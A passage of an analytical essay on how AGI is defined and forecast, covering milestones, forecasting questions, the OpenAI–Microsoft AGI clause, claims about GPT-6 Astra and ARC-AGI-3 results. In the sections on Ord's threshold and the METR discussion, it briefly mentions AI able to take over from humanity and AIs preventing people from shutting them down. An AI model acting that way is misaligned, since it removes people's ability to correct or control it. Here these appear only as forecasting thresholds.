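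Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But the data are limited, and the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent this is mixed. An AI that replaced every researcher might therefore cause an explosion or only a modest speed-up, and we can't determine which by comparing it with human researchers.

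People with very different expectations can use a threshold of this kind. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues for treating AI as a normal technology only until some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Its readers can disagree with Chan and colleagues about whether this will happen and still watch for the same event.

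However, an effect is easiest to measure after it has happened. Chan and colleagues warn that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins, and that most of the relevant data exist only inside AI companies. They want companies to report earlier signs, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the split in spending between staff and computing. These signs are useful, but they are still proxies for the effect.

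A danger threshold also depends on the world's defences. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. The same AI is more dangerous where vaccine production is slow. Tests for danger also often still involve a comparison with humans, since the thresholds in companies' safety policies may depend on how much more a person can do with the AI than without it.

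### Milestones from real work

Another way to avoid a human standard is to name a job and see whether AI does it in practice. The 2023 Second Thoughts essay *Toward Better AI Milestones* proposes that a good milestone should be clear, matter to the economy or society, test the thing of interest directly, and be hard to meet with a trick. Passing the bar exam is only indirect evidence that AI can practise law, so it fails the third condition. "First book by an AI" fails the fourth, because a book by a simple program called Racter came out in 1984, and readers cared about it only because a computer had written it.

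The essay suggests tests such as resolving requests for changes to public software projects, earning money on freelance websites, deciding whether an upset customer should get a refund, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The refund test is a good one because a business would have to trust the AI to resist manipulation, such as a customer's claim to have put it under a spell.

Many of these milestones change as AI improves, a problem that Second Thoughts calls "self-pollution". If AI can fix 60% of the open requests on a software project, people will use it to fix them, leaving only the requests it can't handle. Its score will then fall back towards zero, however good it becomes. One way to avoid this is to count the share of completed requests that AI resolved, but that measures all the AI tools in use together and can't be used to rate a new model.

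Freezing the tasks, as the Remote Labor Index does, works better for testing a particular model. But old tasks can leak into training data, and by 2030 an index of work from 2025 will have become less representative of what clients want.

Second Thoughts finds only two of its milestones fully satisfactory: doing laundry and acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The Putnam is an odd choice, since a competition with fixed problems is the kind of proxy the essay criticises. The essay also expected that proving new theorems would require progress on all the main weaknesses of language models, including memory. But models produced new theorems while they still needed help with much ordinary work, so a real achievement can be almost as misleading as an exam if people treat it as evidence of general ability.

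A milestone can cover just one person's work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher lists tasks from his own job and counts one as done only if he would want to use the result. One task is to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, and an AI agent did part of it but had trouble with the footnotes. He can repeat the test with every new model, though he notes that success at all the tasks wouldn't mean losing his job. The standard is still a human one, because he judges whether the result is good enough to use, and his editor might be stricter.

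### What human comparisons still do better

Defenders of human comparisons can reply that such comparisons describe the AI system itself. A model that diagnoses X-rays as well as a radiologist has that ability in any hospital with suitable equipment. But its N could change because a company raised salaries, and a population of AIs could lose its self-sufficiency because a robot factory closed. Testers can also compare a model with experts before its release, while its effect on a company may take months to appear.

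Human comparisons are also easier to grasp. Someone who tried to explain "Nx AI" in a short entry for general readers struggled to say why those readers should care. Greenblatt describes a 3x AI as feeling about as smart as an engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, though far more knowledgeable, faster and more persistent. He describes a 10x AI as feeling like a median engineer at a top AI company. Without these comparisons, most readers would have little idea what kind of system he meant.

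Cotra would answer that a familiar phrase can hide a disagreement. Two people may both accept that AI will soon match humans at "virtually all cognitive tasks" but mean different things by it. If she asks them whether AI could keep running and growing for centuries after everyone had died, one may say yes and the other may think the question is absurd. Her question exposes that difference better, but it would not help a hospital manager who wants to know whether the software reads scans as well as her radiologists do.

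## How much does the choice of definition change a forecast?

A forecaster who gives a date for "AGI" has to decide what must have happened by then. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the time until their median forecast, the date by which they think powerful AI is as likely as not to have arrived.

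If the gap between two milestones is fixed, switching from one to the other changes a short forecast proportionally more than a long one. Suppose a forecaster expects one milestone in T years and a harder one d years after that. Switching from the first to the second multiplies the wait by (T + d)/T. If d is three years, the wait is multiplied by 1.1 when the first milestone is expected in 30 years, by 2 when it is expected in three years, and by 3 when it is expected in 18 months. But forecasters with a smaller T may also expect a smaller d, so this pattern needs checking against real forecasts.

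### The same forecasters with two definitions

The forecasting website Metaculus has long-running questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". For each, a single system must meet all four conditions and be able to explain what it is doing.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won silver in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
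| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Score 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt |
| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

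In late October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for the first question and 8 November 2030 for the second. In July they had been August 2028 and October 2032. The gap between the two dates shrank from about four years to about three, but the harder milestone went from being three times as far away as the easier one to nearly five times as far away. For these questions, Cotra's "double or triple" is, if anything, too low.

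The comparison isn't perfect, because the 1,800 people who answered one question aren't exactly the 1,900 who answered the other. Answers to a third question, about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will appear, suggest some inconsistency. The median of 357 forecasts is 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Adding medians is only approximate, and far fewer people answered the third question. The order may also make sense if forecasters think robots will be slow to learn to build model cars.

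### Two questions about almost the same event

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which is the survey's definition of HLMI. Others estimate when machines will be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which respondents thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

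| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Ratio of the waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 4.1 |

The 2024 results come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It analysed 1,580 responses from people who had published at leading AI venues. It thinks researchers at the top AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at these venues.

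The two definitions describe nearly the same event, so the factor of four is weaker support for Cotra than it looks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. If respondents took the words literally, the date for occupations could not be later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the surveyors don't know why. They suggest that the definitions and the way they asked the questions may both contribute.

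The order of the questions is one possible reason. In the 2023 edition, people who got the occupation version began by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and naming one they expected to be among the last automated. After picturing a surgeon at work, they may have found full automation harder to imagine than people who had only read the words "every task". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

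AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes pooling the answers into one forecast of when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations". Pooling is reasonable if the answers differ mostly because of noise. But the pooled date depends on how much weight each version gets, and an average of two contradictory answers isn't obviously closer to what the researchers believe.

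So the wording can change a forecast by decades even if it barely changes the event being forecast. This makes Cotra's claim harder to test with surveys, since a different date may not reflect a different milestone.

### Why the gap depends on the forecaster

Cotra's own rough forecasts fit her claim. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AIs to be able to keep AI research going without people within the next couple of years, to matter more to that research than people do a couple of years later, and to do better at it without people within another year. Those milestones are about two, four and five years away, so the last is about two and a half times as far away as the first. In her interview with Lee, she said AI that could sustain itself physically without humans was "more likely than not within 10 years". A reader who heard only that she expects "full automation" could misjudge her timeline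 by a factor of up to five.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are much less sensitive to the definition. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which has to beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. TED-AI is much harder to build, but the forecasters expect automated researchers to get there within months.

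The choice of definition makes a large difference to Greenblatt's forecasts. In Redwood Research's post on software tasks, he predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Someone who defined AGI by time horizon might therefore expect it by then, but Greenblatt gave a probability of just under 30% that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028.

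Cotra is therefore right to say "can easily", but no fixed factor converts a forecast under one definition into a forecast under another. The factor depends on how quickly a forecaster expects one milestone to lead to the next, which is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

### What a gap between two groups can show

People often compare forecasts from different groups as if they concerned the same thing. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few weeks later, the median expert in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute put AGI at 2050. The two dates are 22 years apart partly because the milestones are defined differently and partly because the forecasters hold different beliefs.

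An automated coder only has to replace programmers. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run. The standard is people's performance in 2025. (A footnote in the same article gives a different wording, "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which sounds stricter about people and looser about occupations.)

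The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that condition, the experts give a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

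To separate definition from belief, we would need both groups' forecasts for both milestones. The difference between the Project's date for a coder and the Institute's date for AGI is the sum of two parts:

- the difference between the two groups' dates for an automated coder, which is a matter of belief
- the difference between the Institute's dates for an automated coder and for AGI, which is a matter of definition

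Nobody has published the Institute's date for an automated coder, so we can't calculate either part.

The Institute's other questions give some idea of how much a forecast depends on the definition and on who is asked. The Institute also had its panel predict when an AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the general public, so the groups differed by up to nine years on the same definition. The experts' median for AGI was 20 years later than their median for these software tasks.

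When one definition implies another, we can sometimes tell whether the definitions explain a gap between forecasts. A system that beats the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also beat the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them, so it should meet the Institute's standard unless it costs too much. Anyone who expects TED-AI by a given date should therefore expect the Institute's AGI by about the same date or earlier. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the Institute's experts give their easier milestone only about a 20% chance by 2039. The difference in definitions can't explain why the easier milestone has the later forecast, so most of the gap must come from something else.

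The forecasts probably differ mainly because the forecasters' beliefs differ, but two other things contribute. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, an assumption the Institute's panel does not make. They also made their forecast six months later, after METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had. Some people quickly revised their forecasts in response, including Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes as saying that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. If the Institute had surveyed its panel in November, the panel might also have given earlier dates.

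### How resolution criteria fail

The simplest way a forecast can fail is to have no resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle whether the predicted event has happened. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its nine predictions for the year after October 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report is unusually good about grading itself. It counted two of its previous ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Its rule is to grade a prediction on all its conditions rather than on the easiest one, but the rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027" because that prediction has no conditions.

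The choice of definition could change a forecast by decades. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She and others disagreed. If Ball was right, the prediction "AGI 2027" had already come true when Benaich published it, whereas the Institute's experts would probably expect it to be decades too early.

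A criterion can also fail because an AI meets it without having the ability it was meant to indicate. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with professionals on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out, yet the economic effects remained muted. Such parity had once looked like a good sign that AI could automate office work. A forecaster who had predicted "expert-level office work" and used GDPval to settle the question would have been scored as correct despite the muted effects.

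Time horizons may have the same problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He compares them with OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI. In that data, the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results had predicted. Naam thinks this shows that the forecasts are wrong. It may also show that forecasters translated the milestone badly into a time horizon. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His date for the milestone moved partly because of this change in the proxy, although the milestone's definition stayed the same.

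Metaculus's harder question may also be too easy to satisfy, even though its conditions include a robot. A forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, worried that a rigid system unable to develop truly new abilities could still qualify. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI. The market gave a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak, but so few people had traded on it that the figure is weak evidence.

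A single obscure clause can cause the opposite failure, in which the ability exists but the question stays open. The conditions for weakly general AI allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. This limit made sense as a way to stop a program from memorising the answers, but developers now train models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams. A strict reader could therefore disqualify every leading model, whatever its mathematical ability. Other conditions may go untested, because nobody runs the Loebner contest any more and few companies have a commercial reason to test their models on Montezuma's Revenge.

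The forecasts may already reflect this. When the median was September 2027, Metaculus's range for the middle half of the probability began on 23 September 2026, about a month before the forecast was made, so about a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some of this could come from people who had not updated old forecasts. But some forecasters may think that a system already has the required abilities and has yet to be tested, in which case their forecasts partly predict when someone will test it.

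Some forecasting questions are resolved by human judges, who can ignore an irrelevant clause in a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether more than half its panel would agree that AGI exists, and attached its detailed definition to the question. An earlier tournament, analysed in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, relied on Nick Bostrom's opinion alone. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's behaviour as well as the progress of AI, and a panel may take years to agree that a system is AGI even if it met the written definition from the start.

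### Vagueness close to the threshold

A driver leaving New York for Los Angeles can choose a road and estimate how many days the trip will take without an exact address. An hour from Los Angeles, the driver needs a more specific destination, because the beach and the eastern suburbs may be an hour apart.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point by comparing AGI to a cloud, with superintelligence somewhere above it. From a distance we can see where the cloud is and roughly how far away, but close up it has no clear edge. He thinks both terms are useful despite being vague, but much less useful once we are near the capabilities they describe.

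Ord responds by forecasting the effects he cares about. His threshold is AI capable enough to cause civilisation-scale changes. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because people need it to plan their strategies and careers.

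One critic replied that this makes the vagueness worse. The three examples could happen at very different times, and each is also unclear. People could argue for years about whether AI is able to take over, as they have about whether AGI already exists. It is also hard to tell whether someone is permanently unemployable or just out of work. The critic said that if the aim is to base the debate on something measurable, these milestones will fail in the same way as the term AGI once people get close to them.

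Ord accepted most of this but doubted that a crisp definition would serve his purpose. He wants to know the deadline for solving the problem of making AI safe, or for pausing its development. If he forecast when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline. The forecast would also depend heavily on the last 1% of jobs. Some of these might stay with people because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with how dangerous or useful the AI is.

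Both of them have a point, because they want different things from a forecast. A bet needs criteria that a stranger could apply. Someone choosing a career needs a date that bears on the choice, and can accept that ambiguity about what it refers to makes it uncertain by a year or two. But Ord's approach gets weaker as the date gets nearer, for the reason he himself gives. A person can treat "AI could take over" and "AI has doubled the rate of progress" as the same deadline with ten years to prepare, but not with two.

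Discussions of the METR report show this problem. Lifland said he feared that people could lose control of their future in as little as three months, or within a year. In the replies, which Mowshowitz reproduces, one reader couldn't tell whether this meant something concrete, such as AIs preventing people from shutting them down, and asked whether we might have lost control three months ago. An OpenAI employee explained that some people use "losing control" as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. A three-month forecast leaves no time to find out later which meaning Lifland intended.

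### Whether precise terms reduce disagreement

A precise definition removes disagreements that were only about words and can make real ones easier to see. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027, in roughly the sense of Amodei's "country of geniuses". In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise. He wrote a version that events could prove true or false and gave it a probability of about 6%. Without that version, both sides could have claimed to be right in 2027 by interpreting "powerful AI" differently.

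Sometimes forecasters disagree less than they seem to. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not in 2027 if nobody slows AI down. Mowshowitz puts the chance slightly under 50%. He worries that some people treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, which sounds like a much deeper disagreement than the one he has with the forecasters.

In other cases, forecasters disagree about what happens after the milestone, and defining the milestone better does little to resolve this. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a study in which economists and AI experts forecast how the US economy would perform under different scenarios for AI's abilities. Only 5.2% of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement about which scenario would happen. Most of the rest came from different beliefs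 about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

Precise terms also help show whose judgement to trust, but only when there are many forecasts to check. A single event can't distinguish a forecaster who rightly said 70% from one who wrongly said 60%, because it either happens or doesn't. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, could compare groups because their forecasts were checkable against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. This is a reason to give the Institute's date of 2050 less weight, but it doesn't show how to correct the date. A group that underestimated progress on next year's test scores may be wrong by a different amount, or in the other direction, about when AI will be able to do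 every office job.

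## Who decides whether a system has reached a named level?

For years, some of the money and technology that OpenAI and Microsoft shared depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The two companies therefore had far more at stake than a forecaster, who loses little more than a score when nobody can resolve a question.

### The clause in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this condition through later announcements. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, according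 to Fortune (2025).

The contract was private, and its definition of AGI may have differed from the charter's. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given investors. According to the documents, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test involves no comparison with people. A popular chatbot might pass it despite being worse than most professionals. A system better than every professional might fail if competitors sold something similar for less. Accountants can measure profit, but the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate it, so someone would have to judge that ability before the money came in.

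In October 2025 the companies changed who decides. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced different terms, and the table compares both sets of terms.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |
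| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Access for developers through Microsoft's cloud, Azure | Exclusive until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

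Under the 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to want a later declaration. The panel could have blocked a premature declaration, but it could not have done anything about a late one, at least under the published terms, because its work began only after OpenAI had declared.

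### What the panel would have had to settle

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for announcing no clear definition, no criteria and no names of panel members. It also noted that the heads of both companies had dismissed the idea earlier that year. OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said a company crediting itself with an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

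If the panel had used the charter's definition, it would have had to decide how to measure "most" work. Suppose an AI outperforms people at all office work but no physical work, in an economy where office work accounts for 45% of jobs and 60% of wages. The AI outperforms humans at most work if the panel measures by wages, but not if it measures by jobs. The panel would also have had to choose a reference group for each job and a limit on cost.

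The charter also doesn't specify how much human direction a system can receive and still count as "highly autonomous". OpenAI's "research intern", for example, works under human direction. The word "systems" leaves open whether one system has to do all the work or a collection of specialised ones would count.

The panel would also have had to choose which evidence to use. GPT-5.5 does very well on GDPval and very badly on the Remote Labor Index, so two panels that agreed on the definition could reach opposite verdicts by relying on different tests. Whoever appointed or instructed the members would have had a lot of influence over the result.

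These terms never led to a public decision. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they still didn't publish the definition. Two months later they made the payments independent of OpenAI's technological progress. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read this as the end of the clause. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, more cautiously notes that the published terms don't reveal whether the panel keeps any function. The payments clearly no longer depend on AGI, but Microsoft's rights to research methods still might, since the April announcement doesn't mention them.

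### The argument that human-level AI is already here

Academics have tried to settle the question without a contract. In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in Nature that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't think any single test can establish general intelligence, and they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They compare judging a system to judging other people, whose intelligence we infer from conversation and the problems they solve.

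Johnson, who reported on the essay for the University of California, describes three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors conclude that leading models meet the first two tiers. As evidence of conversational ability, Johnson cites an experiment at the same university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

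They deny that general intelligence requires universal mastery, because no person can do every cognitive task. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that an AI beat the best expert in every field before it counts as AGI. It is less convincing for abilities that nearly everyone has. Most people can't do tensor calculus, and we don't think less of their general intelligence for it. But almost any healthy adult can remember next week what she learned today, and Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score gives GPT-5 zero for this ability.

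Somebody also has to check that an AI at the expert tier has common abilities, even though that tier requires more than ordinary people can do and so seems to make the conclusion safer. People who win olympiad medals already have those abilities, so a test for people doesn't need to list them.

### The replies

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the main published reply, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that success on tests is weak evidence of general intelligence. They say that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened the term. Developers now often train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material. In one medical study they cite, models stayed accurate when the testers removed key information from the questions, which suggests that the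 models weren't relying on the information a doctor would use.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often matched. But when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even if the input flagged the uncertainty. The researchers take this as a sign that similar behaviour can come from different processes. This is a good reason not to trust the ratings alone, but confidence is also behaviour, and a better behavioural test revealed the difference.

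Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Slow adoption could explain both, even if the systems were highly capable.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but engineers built language models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without assuming intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this requirement, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. By the same reasoning, people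 would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

Philosophers raised a more careful version of the worry in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that we judge other people by their behaviour, but says we also know that they are people with brains like ours. Similarly, a shopper can identify an apple by its appearance, but not once she learns that shops have been filled with convincing fakes.

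Maudlin's point counts against Chen and his co-authors because they make a claim about intelligence. The point matters less for most capability labels. A hospital can check that software still reads new patients' scans accurately without deciding whether it is intelligent.

Two other commenters criticized the definition. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his co-authors define AGI by what humans can do, but accuse critics of bias towards humans for requiring a body or control of movement. Will Conner thought that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. Chen and his co-authors answer that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question. An oracle could be AGI in their sense, but it wouldn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires highly autonomous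 systems.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports a briefing at which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model". He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. By then OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had reached AGI, so his opinion did not affect them.

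Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the processors used to train and run AI. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. TechSpot (2026) adds that Huang had already declared AGI once that year on different grounds, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

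Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, of which an AI should complete at least eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing. But it also criticises Marcus because, after helping to develop the AGI score, he was now using a different list, with some items that look more like superintelligence.

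The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, therefore compared Astra with tests researchers had already proposed, from Turing's imitation game and Nilsson's employment test to the ten tasks. It concluded that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, it could list only evidence from earlier GPT models.

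The society also pointed to a proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI disclosed the solution within days of the two statements. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalize and check it, so it is poor evidence about Astra even if it is correct. A company can easily seem to have AGI if the public combines the best results of all its systems.

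### Two scores on one test

The most striking independent result came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the organisation ARC Prize. It puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so the AI has to work out the goal and how the environment behaves, then plan its actions.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

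The standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since they all work under the same conditions. There is a good case for using the higher score to compare Astra with people. A person exploring a strange environment doesn't lose her train of thought after every move, so a harness that interrupts the model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage. But anyone who quotes 99.9% should also mention the adapter, because Astra's ability to carry its reasoning forward depends partly on the software around it.

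ARC Prize cautioned that even a near-perfect score on this test isn't proof of AGI. This seems right, because the test covers only learning in small artificial environments. But the result does weaken the claim, made by Quattrociocchi and his co-authors months before Astra, that AI systems remain limited when they face something new. ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test how systems handle new situations.

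### When the claimant chooses the test

OpenAI's own results for Astra range from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 41.4% on AutomationBench, so enthusiasts and sceptics can each quote a result that supports their view. The choice of results would matter just as much if every test had a good human baseline. If an AI beat the typical educated adult on sixty of a hundred reasonable tests, a company could accurately report twenty wins and a critic twenty losses.

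Aguilera Briones proposes a framework for judging definitions of AGI before anyone uses them to judge a system. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** whether other people could carry out the test and get the same result.
- **Generality:** whether the system must succeed across a range of domains fixed in advance, or in conditions it wasn't prepared for.
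- **Autonomy:** whether the definition states what part autonomy plays. A definition that explicitly doesn't require autonomy can still rate high.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the reference group, or some other standard, precisely enough to test.
- **Stability:** whether results stay comparable over time, with no changes to the rule after the results are in.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
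|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently, as tested by ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

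The definition in the top row does worst because it doesn't fix the tasks or the people. A claimant can choose both after seeing how the system performs, and can nearly always find a choice that lets it pass. Aguilera Briones illustrates this with the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim succeeds if the claimant picks the tasks, but fails on the AGI score, which requires the AI to match the same adult in all ten domains.

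These low ratings are less damaging than they look, because Aguilera Briones wrote the definition himself by combining phrases that often appear in claims about AGI. Real arguments may be more specific. The essay in Nature would probably rate high on autonomy, since it states that autonomy isn't needed, and better than low on generality, since it names several domains. It would still have trouble with stability, because it relies on a body of evidence and sets no threshold. The high rating for the AGI score's comparison group seems generous, since nobody has tested a sample of educated adults on the score's tasks.

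Fixing the tests in advance would stop claimants from choosing them afterwards. But testers still have to replace a test once developers have trained their systems for it, and the old and new scores then can't be compared. For this reason Aguilera Briones rates the ARC tests as only partially stable, though he thinks the organisers handled the change from the first version to the second well.

### Who gains from the verdict

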